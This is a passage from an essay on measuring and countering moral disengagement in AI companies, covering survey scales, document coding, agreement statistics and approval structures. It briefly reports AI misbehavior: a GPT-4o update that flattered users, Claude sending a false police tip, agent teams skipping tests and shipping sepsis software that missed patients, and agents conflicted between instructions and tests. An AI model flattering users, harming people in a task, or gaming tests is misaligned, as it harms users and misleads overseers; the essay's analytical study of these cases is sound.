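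### Eight statements about people in general

Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, built a short scale for measuring adults' tendency to morally disengage. They started with 74 statements, tried them on 454 employed people, and cut the list in stages to eight, one for each of Bandura's mechanisms. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements include "Taking personal credit for ideas that were not your own is no big deal" and "People who get mistreated have usually done something to bring it on themselves."

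Scores on the eight-statement scale correlated at 0.90 with scores on a 24-statement version, so shortening it lost little. Its reliability, meaning how consistently people answer the statements, ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 in five samples, and the usual minimum is 0.70. Moore and colleagues then tested whether the scale predicted unethical behavior in four of those samples.

| Who took the scale | What the researchers compared it with | Correlation |
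|---|---|---|
| 272 American undergraduates | Their own reports, a month later, of cheating, lying and stealing | 0.31 |
| 304 business students | Whether they would obey a boss and send a client a fraudulent fax, in a written case | 0.23 |
| 250 American undergraduates | Whether, playing a manager, they would blame a subordinate for a $90,000 error to save their own bonus | 0.23 |
| 141 American employees | Ratings of their unethical behavior at work by a supervisor and by a coworker | 0.47 and 0.52 |

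The fax case is the closest to a deployment decision, because someone in authority wanted the harmful thing done. Of the business students who answered, 18 percent said they would send the fax. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of sending it by 2.15. For a student with an 18 percent chance, one more point would raise the chance to about 32 percent. But the students were completing a class assignment and had no job to lose by refusing.

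The employees' results are stronger because other people judged their behavior. But the employees were young, with an average age of 26, and they passed the survey to their supervisor and coworker themselves, so those on bad terms with their boss may not have taken part.

Moore and colleagues pool the four samples, correct for measurement error, and estimate a correlation of 0.36 between scores on the scale and unethical behavior. They suggest that the scale may be the best predictor among the personal characteristics researchers have studied, though it leaves about 87 percent of the differences between people unexplained. They also argue that explaining even 3 percent matters because 3 percent of the world's fraud losses would be $87 billion, but explaining 3 percent of the variation in who misbehaves is not the same as preventing 3 percent of the losses.

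They suggest that employers could try the scale on job applicants, without showing the scores to the people hiring until it is clear whether the scores predict misconduct. That caution is sensible, because an AI company that chose its release managers by their scores would turn away many people who would have behaved well. It would also learn nothing about how people inside the company talk about harm.

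### Sixteen statements about "my organisation"

People who wouldn't normally make excuses for wrongdoing may work in a place where everyone does. Organizational moral disengagement is the members' shared perception that their organization excuses wrongdoing in these ways. Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues measured it in *The suspension of morality in organisations* (2024) by asking workers to describe their employer instead of themselves. Researchers following Bandura had measured a group's confidence similarly, by asking each member what the group could do.

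Their scale has two statements for each mechanism, and respondents rate them from 1 (not at all agree) to 5 (completely agree). The table paraphrases all sixteen. A shorter version uses one statement from each pair.

| Mechanism | In both versions | Only in the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Cheating a little is acceptable if it helps save jobs | Being "conservative with the truth" is acceptable if it protects our reputation |
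| Euphemistic labeling | "Glossing over" facts with customers is our standard practice | Leaving things out or exaggerating in negotiations is just "playing the game" |
| Advantageous comparison | Our competitors grossly misrepresent their products, so we can inflate ours a bit | Our small irregularities are nothing beside other companies' illegal activities |
| Displacement of responsibility | Doing something questionable is fine, since we are following the rules | Employees who do as their manager asks aren't considered responsible |
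| Diffusion of responsibility | It is often unclear how decisions were made, so nobody can be held accountable for harm | We often split up responsibilities so that nobody can be held accountable |
| Disregard of consequences | Questionable shortcuts are fine, since nobody has proved they do harm | Small lies for the company hurt nobody |
| Dehumanization | End users are "faceless numbers", so we needn't worry about them | Customers are "cash cows", and how we treat them doesn't matter if they buy |
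| Attribution of blame | If we misuse people's data, they should have protected their privacy | If users have problems, they probably didn't follow the instructions |

The two statements on diffusion of responsibility are a weak point because an employee who agrees that nobody can tell how decisions get made may be describing the company accurately and disapproving of it. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed could have agreed with both statements because of how their industry divides up work, whether or not anyone used that division as an excuse. In the first three samples, answers to these two statements, and to those about users who don't follow instructions, were also less closely related to the rest of the scale than most answers were.

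Fida and colleagues had to show that the scale doesn't just measure respondents' own moral disengagement, since people who make excuses may assume that their employer does too. They gave the same people eight statements about personal excuses at work and compared two models. One model had a single trait behind all the answers. The other had two related traits, one behind the answers about the company and one behind the answers about personal excuses. The table shows how well each model fits the answers on a standard measure, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

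| Sample | Correlation between the two scales | Fit with one trait | Fit with two traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 301 workers in the UK | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 297 workers in the UK | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 297 workers in Italy | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 3,050 workers in Italy | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The two-trait model fits better every time, though only slightly in the first sample. The correlations are high enough that a worker's view of the company probably still partly reflects the worker.

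The company scale also helped predict workers' willingness to act unethically on the company's behalf. In the first UK sample, it improved predictions of that willingness ten months later, after the researchers controlled for personal disengagement. In the second, it predicted willingness five months later even after they also controlled for initial willingness, while the personal scale added nothing. This is the best evidence that workers' perception of the company comes before their willingness. But about half of the second sample had dropped out by then, and the study measured only what people said they would do, such as misrepresent the truth to make the company look good.

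### 113 Italian companies

For the largest study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 3,050 workers at 113 medium and large private companies in Italy, an average of 27 per company, using the eight-statement version. A personnel manager, chief executive or finance chief at each company said whether it had a code of conduct and whether it had formal anonymous channels for reporting wrongdoing. About 72 percent had a code and 63 percent had such channels.

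The average score was 1.75, between "not at all agree" and "slightly agree". Workers in companies with higher scores were more willing to act unethically for the company (a correlation of 0.57) and more often kept quiet about wrongdoing they had noticed (0.38). Once the researchers controlled for the company score, the average level of personal disengagement in a company no longer helped to explain either outcome. They had also expected people with a strong personal tendency to disengage morally to behave worse in high-scoring companies than elsewhere, but did not find this.

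As Fida and colleagues had predicted, companies with anonymous reporting channels had lower scores. Unexpectedly, companies with a code of conduct had higher scores. The researchers suggest that some codes are a facade, and that a company with a good-looking code may not notice how its staff excuse wrongdoing.

Both associations are fairly weak. Taken separately, the correlations are −0.19 for channels and 0.13 for codes, and neither is statistically significant. They become significant when the model includes both, because companies with a code usually have channels too, and each partly hides the effect of the other. The joint associations, calculated from the published correlations, are about −0.30 for channels and 0.25 for codes. In this model, companies that have a code but no channel for reporting breaches tend to have the highest scores.

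That plausibly describes a facade, but the study measured everything once, so it can't show that codes or channels cause anything. The bad conduct may have come first, with the company writing a code after a scandal. Large companies may be more likely both to have a code and to divide work so finely that nobody feels answerable. A code might also teach employees to recognize excuses they used to overlook, which would raise the score without making anyone behave worse. Managers who already wanted to hear bad news may be more likely to set up channels, and those managers could be the reason for the low scores. Surveying companies before and after they introduced a channel, alongside similar companies that didn't, would provide much better evidence.

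The study also wasn't about AI companies. Sixty percent of the workers were in manufacturing, 27 percent in services and 13 percent in retail. Factory workers usually know what their product does and who buys it, but people who train a general-purpose model may know neither, so they could interpret the survey's statements differently.

### How many people have to answer

Employees of the same company answer questions about moral disengagement differently, so the company's average score depends partly on who responds. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that lies between companies rather than between employees of the same company. Fida and colleagues found an ICC of 0.18, so 82 percent of the variation was within companies.

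Averaging reduces the effect of these disagreements. If *k* people answer, the reliability of the company's average is

*k* · ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) · ICC).

A reliability of 0.70 means that 70 percent of the variation among company averages reflects real differences between companies. With an ICC of 0.18, the formula shows that a company needs at least 11 respondents to reach 0.70 (1.98 / 2.80 = 0.71) and at least 19 to reach 0.80 (3.42 / 4.24 = 0.81). If AI companies resembled one another more and the ICC were only 0.10, the minimums would be 21 and 36.

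Fida and colleagues report a reliability of 0.95, but the formula gives 0.86 for their 27 respondents per company. Reaching 0.95 would take 87 per company. Their figures for personal disengagement and willingness to act unethically are also higher than the formula gives (0.94 and 0.96, against 0.84 and 0.88). They don't state how they calculated these figures. The difference doesn't undermine their decision to use company averages, since 0.86 is well above the 0.60 they required, but the lower figure is the better one for planning a survey.

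The formula also assumes that respondents are a fair sample of the staff. If Ardley's chief executive picked nineteen loyal employees, the survey would reliably measure the views of loyal employees, not those of the whole staff. Even a fair sample would consist mostly of people who had no part in approving the cameras, so the score would describe the company rather than the chief executive's reasons for approving them.

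### A draft for AI companies

The statements below adapt the approach to AI deployment. They are an untested draft and aren't ready for scoring a company. Each would follow the words "In my organization, the usual view is that", so that employees report an attitude and not just how the company divides its work. Respondents would also need a "don't know" option.

| Mechanism | Draft statement |
|---|---|
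| Moral justification | the importance of our mission makes up for the people our systems hurt |
| Euphemistic labeling | it is better to describe harm in technical terms, so that it sounds less serious |
| Advantageous comparison | known faults in our systems don't matter much, because competitors' systems are worse |
| Displacement of responsibility | what a system does to people is the customer's responsibility once we have sold it |
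| Diffusion of responsibility | when several teams have approved a release, nobody in particular has to answer for the harm it does |
| Disregard of consequences | there is no need to look for harm after a release unless somebody complains |
| Dehumanization | the people our systems get wrong are just an error rate |
| Attribution of blame | anyone our systems harm has probably brought it on themselves |

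Some of these statements have problems. An employee could agree with the statement about competitors because the company has compared error rates carefully and is right. The statement on displacement mentions only the customer, but staff might also shift responsibility to the law, a superior or the model. A longer draft would need a statement for each, and a test of whether those statements measure the same thing.

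The work of Moore and Fida suggests most of the steps for validating the draft:

1. Write several times as many statements as the scale needs. Fida and colleagues began with 33 and kept 16.
2. Ask people who know the theory to match each statement to a mechanism, and rewrite or drop any that fewer than three-quarters of them match correctly.
3. Interview engineers, sales staff and managers at AI companies about what each statement means to them, and ask those who agree with it whether they are describing an excuse or a good reason.
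4. Survey a few hundred AI workers, check that the answers hang together, and repeat the check with different people.
5. Show that the scale differs from personal disengagement, from general measures of a company's ethical culture, and from simply disliking AI.
6. Survey enough people in enough groups to calculate the ICC. There aren't 113 leading AI companies, so researchers may have to compare product teams.
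7. Test whether scores predict something outside the survey, such as how often a team later releases a system over its testers' objections, as counted by someone who hasn't seen the scores.

The last step matters most, because a scale that predicts only other survey answers may be measuring how people tend to answer surveys. This step also depends most on the company's cooperation.

### Safe answers, closed doors and empty desks

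Employees may give the answers they think are safe. Moore and colleagues checked for this with a standard questionnaire that detects people who want to look good, for example by claiming never to resent being asked to return a favor. In their first four samples, its correlation with the moral disengagement scale was between −0.16 and 0.08, which is reassuring. Among the employees in the fifth sample it was −0.33, so those keener to look good tended to admit to fewer excuses. The questionnaire is also better at detecting a wish to look good than the caution of someone who suspects that the boss will read the answers.

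Fear would distort comparisons between companies most, because employees would be most afraid to answer frankly where managers punish criticism. The worst company in a survey could then have one of the lowest scores for moral disengagement. Fida and colleagues promised anonymity, and Ipsos did not give the researchers the companies' names. That probably helped people to be frank, but it also means that nobody can check the scores against what the companies did. An AI company's staff would have another reason to be cautious if they expected a lawyer to ask for the results one day.

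Companies can also refuse to take part. In Italy, Ipsos discussed the study with each company before collecting answers, and the paper doesn't report how many turned it down. Companies with something to hide were probably more likely to refuse, so the average of 1.75 may be too low for Italian companies in general.

Researchers can survey employees without the company's permission by contacting them directly. Maftei, Holman and Elenescu (2022), in *The Dark Web of Machiavellianism and Psychopathy*, recruited 114 employees of international IT companies in Romania through LinkedIn messages. To draw conclusions about a particular company this way, a researcher would have to recruit at least eleven of its employees. Maftei and colleagues didn't try to score companies. They call what they measured "organizational moral disengagement", but their examples are about personal excuses, such as the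 idea that teasing a coworker doesn't really hurt them. Readers therefore have to check the survey statements before comparing two studies that use the same term.

People who have left can't answer a staff survey. Jacob Coxon, for example, would be missing from any survey of Anthropic's staff after September 2026. Suppose nineteen people at Ardley give the company an average score of 2.0, and then the four most critical, who each gave it a 4, resign over the cameras. The average of the remaining fifteen is about 1.5, so Ardley would seem to have improved when it had only lost the people who objected.

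Ogunfowora and colleagues found that people who morally disengage more are also more inclined to quit, so some of those who leave may be excuse-makers rather than critics. A researcher could ask people who had left in the past two years the same questions about their last months in the job. Some may be careful about what they say because of agreements they signed, and those who left angry may remember the company as worse than it was.

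## Can it be measured from documents and decision records?

A staff survey would miss the four critics who resigned from Ardley, but their emails and test reports may still be on the company's servers. The files are also dated, so an investigator can see whether an excuse came before or after a decision. But the people who wrote them weren't answering a researcher's question, so the researcher has to decide what counts as an excuse.

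### Tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silica

In *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009), White, Bandura and Bero measured moral disengagement in the internal documents and public statements of four industries that had damaged people's health. The industries were tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (a gas used to make plastic) and the trades whose workers got silicosis, a lung disease, from breathing silica dust. The researchers read each text and recorded which mechanisms of moral disengagement appeared in it, concentrating on how the industries handled research. One document they cite is a tobacco company's 1963 cable about disclosing its nicotine research to the Surgeon General's committee.

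Each of the four industries used all but one of the mechanisms. The companies claimed a worthy purpose for harmful work, described it in sanitized language, displaced and diffused responsibility, disputed the harm, and compared themselves with something worse. They disparaged both their victims and their critics. Disparaging critics would matter at an AI company, where the critic is often a researcher or a former employee.

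The finding is weaker than it seems because the four industries produced so many documents. If a harmless company used a mechanism in only 1 percent of its passages, a researcher who read 500 passages would still have a 99 percent chance of finding it at least once. The documents also weren't a random sample. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz had collected those on lead, vinyl chloride and silica for their own research, which included the book *Deceit and Denial*, so they were probably looking for the most damaging ones.

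Much of the method would still suit AI companies. A researcher can compare what a company told its staff about a risk in internal documents with what it told customers in public statements. The focus on research fits too, because model testing, like health studies in the tobacco industry, is where a company first learns of a harm and has the most reason to delay or rename the result.

Studying AI companies this way would be harder for two reasons. By 2009 it was settled that smoking kills, so coders could easily classify a tobacco company's claim that the evidence was unclear. Experts still disagree about many harms from AI, so an AI company that makes the same claim may honestly doubt the evidence. Lawsuits had also put millions of tobacco documents into a public archive, whereas outsiders know about AI companies' internal discussions mostly from leaks and from extracts chosen by opposing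 lawyers.

### Coding a company's decisions

The researcher should start by choosing decisions rather than documents. The safest choice is every release in a fixed period, such as the 40 that Ardley approved in two years, or a random sample of them. Picking the releases that made the news would bias the sample toward the expected result.

The next step is to collect the same records for each release, such as the test report, the approval form, the minutes, the approvers' messages and the public announcement. Without a fixed list, a study might have 500 emails for one release because a court demanded them, and only a press release for another. Public statements are the easiest records to get, but they are the weakest evidence of what anyone thought while deciding. *The Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in George W. Bush’s “War on Terror”* (Cartledge, Bowman-Grieve and Palasinski, 2015), for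 example, is based on a president's rhetoric.

Someone then splits the records into passages and notes whether each was written before or after the approval. The timing matters because, as *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees’ Behavior* explains, moral disengagement can work in advance or as an excuse afterwards.

The coders also need a written rule for each mechanism, with a similar-looking case that doesn't count. These rules are a first attempt.

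| Mechanism | Mark a passage that | Leave a passage that |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | offers a worthy purpose as a reason to accept a harm | reports evidence of a benefit, such as break-in figures |
| Euphemistic labeling | fails the substitution test, because a plain rewrite makes the case less convincing | uses a technical term and states the harm beside it |
| Advantageous comparison | excuses a harm by pointing to something worse | compares two options that are both still open |
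| Displacement of responsibility | treats someone or something else as the author of a step the company took | correctly records who took a step |
| Diffusion of responsibility | treats the number of approvers as a reason why none of them must answer | lists who approved what |
| Disregard of consequences | plays down a known harm or turns down a chance to measure it | gives an estimate and its source |
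| Dehumanization | treats the people affected as objects or a nuisance | counts the people affected |
| Attribution of blame | says the victims brought the harm on themselves | records a user's mistake as one cause, with evidence |

These rules don't require coders to judge what the writer intended, but the rule in *PRISON* (2025), which tests language models in invented crime stories, does. It counts a suspect's statement as moral disengagement only if the suspect bears the main responsibility, the statement makes that blame look smaller than someone else's, and the suspect intends to escape responsibility. A coder can check the first two conditions against a company's files, but intent is what the inquiry is trying to establish. If coders guess at it, the study will report their guesses as findings.

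Coders shouldn't know how a release turned out, because someone who has heard about an eviction will read "a small number of courtesy verifications" very differently. Before coding begins, someone else should remove names, products and anything written after the approval. This won't always work, since many readers would recognize Grok or Pegasus from a description. To check, the researcher can ask the coders at the end to guess which releases caused harm. If they do much better than chance, they probably knew the outcomes.

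Finally, two people code the same passages separately. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI agent, two coders began with 40 turns, compared their answers and revised the rules where they had disagreed. They then coded 200 new turns, and the researchers reported agreement only for those. Agreement on the first 40 would have been inflated because the coders had already discussed them. The coders also saw the two turns before each one. A company's coders would need similar context, since a reply such as "Fine, ship it" means little without the message it answers.

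### What an agreement figure means

Suppose two coders read 200 passages from Ardley's files and mark each one yes or no for displacement of responsibility.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| First coder: no | 12 | 130 | 142 |
| Total | 52 | 148 | 200 |

They agree on 170 passages, or 85 percent. But both said no most of the time, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

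κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

*P*o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *P*e is the agreement expected by chance. The first coder said yes to 29 percent of the passages and the second to 26 percent. If they had given these answers at random, they would both have said yes to 0.29 × 0.26 = 7.5 percent and both said no to 0.71 × 0.74 = 52.5 percent. *P*e is therefore about 0.60, and κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.62.

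Landis and Koch's scale, which *Exploring the potential of large language models in nutrition behavior prediction* reproduces, labels anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement. That label is too generous for Ardley's coders, because with only 200 passages their true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. The second coder also confirmed only 40 of the 58 passages that the first one marked, so nearly a third of the first coder's findings depended on the coder.

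Kappa can be low even when two coders usually agree, if nearly all the answers are the same. In *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments*, a person and the language model GPT-4o agreed on 83.7 percent of 471 comments about whether the commenter reported a good result. Kappa was only 0.297, because about nine in ten of the comments did report one. In office records, this problem would probably affect dehumanization most, because few people put it in writing. A researcher should report percent agreement beside kappa for each mechanism and add passages where the rare mechanisms are likely to appear.

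High agreement between coders doesn't show that the coding rules are right. Two coders could both mark "the authority decides who gets a letter" as displacing responsibility, although the sentence is true. Someone with access to the contracts and system logs has to check separately which marked statements are false or leave out the company's own part.

### Language models as coders

A language model could read every message in a company's files, which would be impractical for any team of people. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used one to code company documents for Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, so the evidence comes from studies of related concepts.

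The closest concept to moral disengagement is the techniques of neutralization, the excuses that the criminologists Sykes and Matza described in 1957, such as denying responsibility or condemning one's accusers. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, two models from different companies coded AI answers to workplace dilemmas for these techniques. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.64 for condemning the accusers to 0.94 for pleading necessity. A doctoral student who hadn't seen the models' codes coded 141 of the answers and reached a kappa of about 0.81 with each model.

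Those figures are as good as most pairs of people achieve, but the task was easy. The answers were short and usually gave their excuses openly, while a manager's email may contain only part of an excuse, mixed in with other business. One of the two models also rarely marked condemnation of the accusers, even where the student later decided that it was present. When the researchers moved on to transcripts of cheating, that model's provider blocked most of the requests, and they had to replace the model. Requests to code a company's worst emails could be blocked too.

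The study also shows why a keyword search is inadequate. The researchers had planned to use one to find reports in which an AI agent admitted a conflict between its instructions and its tests. The search found 95, while the models found 259 that disclosed the conflict at least partly. Many of the missed reports used neutral phrases such as "compatibility value", the kind of wording a study of euphemism needs to catch.

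Other researchers have started from Bandura's theory but measured something else. *Toward Transformer-Based NLP for Extracting Psychosocial Indicators of Moral Disengagement* describes an early model that looked for signs of the mechanisms in posts from five online communities. Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Social Regard*, had people score how a writer regards each person or topic mentioned, for instance as harmful or as a victim. Agreement between scorers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.71 to 0.91, but the researchers calculated it after removing scores that broke the instructions and reviewing outliers, so agreement on the raw scores would be lower. A model trained on such scores may detect that a sales manager blames tenants, but it can't determine whether the blame is an excuse.

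Subtler techniques seem harder to detect. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), a paper on propaganda, a trained detector agreed well with people about loaded language (kappa 0.70 to 0.75) but much less consistently about exaggeration and minimization (0.27 to 0.60). Recognizing minimization requires some idea of how large the harm was, which a single passage may not provide.

Researchers also disagree about how well models recognize moral content. Skórski (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that models fine-tuned for the task did better than models given only written instructions. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), models marked passages as moralizing more readily than people did. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), an independent expert usually sided with the models against the human annotators, but reviewed only posts where the models had found more moral content than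 the annotators had, so the review could not show what the models missed. All three studies used older models, and newer ones may do better. I would still want people to code several hundred passages from the company in question before trusting any model with the rest.

A model's errors can also create false patterns. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared automatic classifiers with human labels on news comments, and 12 of the 14 classifier settings showed more contagion between comments than the human labels did. If a model misclassified technical prose as euphemism, a company with many engineers would look more morally disengaged than one with many salespeople.

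Companies could also use language models to rewrite their documents to score well, a problem researchers have already met in environmental reporting. The best model in *DeepGreen* (2025) separated substantive from symbolic disclosures by Chinese companies about as accurately as trained analysts usually do. But *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) showed that another language model can easily rewrite a company's planned climate measures as completed ones, and the researchers expect an arms race between the models companies write with and the models that score them. A company that knew the eight rules above could quickly have its approval memos rewritten to satisfy all of them.

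### Measures that don't depend on wording

Some evidence is harder to rewrite because it concerns what people did. The simplest measure is the share of releases with a named approver, a person who accepted responsibility in writing before the release. If 30 of Ardley's 40 releases had one, its score would be 75 percent.

A company can raise this score by naming an approver who couldn't have refused, which sets that person up as a moral crumple zone. It can also shorten the list of releases by calling some of them updates or pilots. OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and Rite Aid called eight years of face recognition a pilot. Researchers should therefore build the list from technical logs of software changes and check whether each named approver has ever turned anything down.

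A second measure is the share of proposed releases that reviewers stopped or changed. A share of zero may mean that the review is a formality, but it can also occur by chance when there are few releases. If reviewers stop or change one release in ten on average, there is about a 4 percent chance that 30 in a row will pass unchanged. A high share isn't necessarily good, since it could mean that the engineers keep submitting unfinished work.

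Managers can inflate the figure by occasionally submitting a hopeless proposal or by counting a corrected typing error as a change. Careful staff can unintentionally lower it by asking reviewers informally and dropping bad ideas before anyone files a form. Researchers would prevent the easiest tricks by counting only changes that delayed a release, removed a feature or limited who could use the system.

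The time from warning to action is probably the most informative measure, because it records what people did once they knew. The clock starts when anyone reports a specific risk and stops when somebody fixes it, limits the system, or signs a reason for doing nothing. Companies can distort the average by leaving out warnings that are still open. Suppose Ardley gets ten warnings and acts on four, after 5, 9, 10 and 20 days. It can report an average response time of 11 days while six warnings remain open. It should report how many remained open after 30 and 90 days.

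Managers can also shorten the measured time between a warning and a response by taking an empty step, such as opening a ticket or forming a working group, or keep the measurement from starting by discouraging written warnings. A company that doesn't look for problems can score well without manipulating the measure. Nobody at Anthropic knew for 72 days that Claude had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a measurement that starts with a warning would have left out all of that time. So researchers also need the time from the event to its discovery.

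These figures show whether people at the company acted as if somebody had to answer for its decisions, which is useful evidence to set beside the coded passages. They don't measure anyone's feelings. A manager could sign every release by name and still be morally disengaged, and a conscientious company could score badly because its records are chaotic.

### Why scandals alone mislead

Both methods fail if researchers apply them only to companies that are already in trouble, because the same language may be common elsewhere. Suppose coders find phrases such as "the customer decides" or "a small proportion of alerts" in the files of 70 out of 100 harmful releases. If the same phrases appear in the files of 60 percent of harmless releases, because busy people write that way, they are only slightly more common in the harmful cases.

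Suppose an investigator examines a new release and finds the phrases, and 10 percent of releases of that kind turn out to be harmful. Out of 1,000 such releases, 100 would be harmful, and 70 of those would contain the phrases. Of the 900 harmless releases, 540 would contain them too. So 70 of the 610 releases with the phrases would be harmful, and finding the phrases raises the probability of harm only from 10 percent to 11.5 percent.

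The share among harmless releases decides how much the phrases are worth.

| Harmful releases with the phrases | Harmless releases with the phrases | Suspicion after finding them, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 11.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 20.6% |
| 70% | 5% | 60.9% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. White and colleagues couldn't have found out, because all four industries they studied had harmed people. The surveillance and chatbot cases don't help either, since they became public because something had gone wrong. Finding several mechanisms in one file helps less than it seems to, because a person who writes one sentence that fits a mechanism probably writes others.

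### The comparison study that is missing

The missing study would compare harmful releases with harmless ones of a similar kind and date from the same companies. A panel that had not seen the approval files would decide which releases were harmful by looking at what happened to people. Coders who did not know what happened would search the files for phrases that suggest moral disengagement. The study would also have to include proposals that reviewers rejected, since the phrases may be just as common in those.

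But harm depends partly on luck. Ardley's cameras might have misread the tenant's brother only twice. A sharper comparison would take systems whose testers reported a specific risk before approval, and compare those that managers approved unchanged with those they repaired or dropped. Managers in both groups would have known of a danger, so ignorance couldn't explain the difference. Bandura's theory predicts that the mechanisms would appear more often in the records of systems approved unchanged, and that they would appear before approval. If they appeared only after complaints began, they would be excuses for a decision made for other reasons. They would just be ordinary office language if they were equally common in both groups.

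To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 60 percent, researchers would need about 350 releases in each group. Few companies have had that many releases that began with a written warning. For a difference between 70 and 40 percent, researchers would need about 40 in each group, or somewhat more because releases from one company tend to resemble each other. A realistic study could therefore find only large differences, but small ones would hardly help an investigator.

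The main obstacle is getting the records. Companies could let outsiders code them on site and publish only the totals, but those with the most to hide would probably refuse, as they would with surveys. A single willing company could still learn something from the records of its last 40 releases, and it could start without waiting for a scandal.

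## Which company structures make these rationalizations harder?

Ten of Ardley's last 40 releases had no named approver, and six warnings were still open. The company could change how it approves releases, and the most useful changes would remove a condition that an excuse depends on. For example, "Legal, security and product all signed off" works only when many people sign and none of them answers for the result, and "Nobody in the pilot complained" works only while tenants have no number to call.

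The evidence comes from laboratory experiments, a test on AI programs, and a few companies whose structures came under pressure. Nobody has randomly assigned AI companies to different approval systems and compared the harm they did.

### One name for each release

The simplest way to counter diffusion of responsibility is to have one person agree in writing, before each release, to answer for it.

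In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, and one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. The supervisors in Bandura's shock experiment also punished more harshly when they shared responsibility, and people in the mouse experiment took the money more often in groups of eight than alone.

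Naming an owner would help more in some of these situations than in others. The students could leave the job to somebody else, and naming one person removes that option. Many people in the mouse experiment took the money because they thought refusing wouldn't save any mice, and naming an owner wouldn't change that. An owner has the same excuse if the release will go ahead whatever they do.

It also matters when the owner learns of the job. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed and care about how they reached the decision. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. So an owner whom Ardley names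 after the eviction will probably write a defense, and one who answers only to a chief executive eager for the contract will probably write what she wants to read.

### A test on teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed comparison of these arrangements, studies AI agents rather than people. It compares single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model and doing the same work. All the models were made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work.

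In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They had to choose between these goals because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 percent would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

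In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and five points or less with the two least capable ones.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and tried a dozen remedies, which fall into eight kinds.

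| What the researchers changed | Did it close the gap in the sepsis task? |
|---|---|
| Gave the team a group chat | Partly, with two models |
| Made reviewers approve each piece of work | No |
| Told those reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system | No |
| Told every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety | No |
| Told programmer agents to report safety concerns to the manager | No |
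| Had the manager write a safety specification for everyone | Modestly and inconsistently |
| Named one programmer agent as safety lead, with power to change any file | With three models, but unevenly with the other two |
| Named a safety lead and wrote the specification | Yes, reliably |

The researchers also had another model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they less often found out that it was missing patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to fix it. Averaged over the models, the single agents' detection rate was 24 points higher than the teams'. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The safety lead's benefit shrank in much the same way, but the specification's did not, so it probably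 worked by making agents more cautious.

The results were less clear in a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation. The gaps were smaller, and testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The study tested AI agents, so it is not evidence about guilt. Developers train AI agents to stay within their instructions, which is usually sensible, whereas an engineer may stay within hers because she is busy or afraid of her boss. But Srinivasan and colleagues could compare arrangements that no company would let a researcher compare. Giving one agent the whole system to look after often helped, while telling every agent to be responsible did not. These results are a good reason to run the same comparison with human teams.

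### What the owner must be able to do

When a company names an owner for a decision, it also gives its executives someone to blame. Ardley could make a junior product manager sign for the cameras, knowing that he wouldn't dare refuse, and point to his signature after the eviction. He would then be a moral crumple zone, and the executives would have a better excuse than the one they lost, because they could displace responsibility onto a particular person who had accepted it in writing.

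The safety lead in the AI teams had more than a title, since it could change any file, whichever agent had written it. A human owner needs comparable powers:

- to stop or postpone the release without permission from anyone who gains from it
- to see every test result, contract and complaint, and to question the customer
- to spend enough working time on the release to check what others have told them
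- to refuse without losing their job, bonus or next promotion.

The second power would have mattered most at Ardley, because an owner who saw the night error rate but not the three-alert rule could not have foreseen what happened to the tenant's brother.

The chief executive already has most of these powers, but she has the strongest interest in the contract, and in a larger company she couldn't study every release. She could instead sign a separate statement that the owner had the information, time and authority to say no. If the statement turned out to be false, responsibility would return to her.

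The company also has to decide what owners answer for. Punishing them for harm that nobody could have foreseen would discourage capable people from taking the job. It is fairer, and probably more useful, to judge them on what they knew, what they asked and what they did about the answers.

### A release review with a veto

The owner of a release usually wants it to succeed, so a company also needs reviewers who don't share that interest. They should work outside the product team, and the release should require their agreement. This makes it harder to disregard consequences or to displace responsibility onto users or test scores. When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, some expert testers had doubts, but the managers didn't need their agreement and went ahead.

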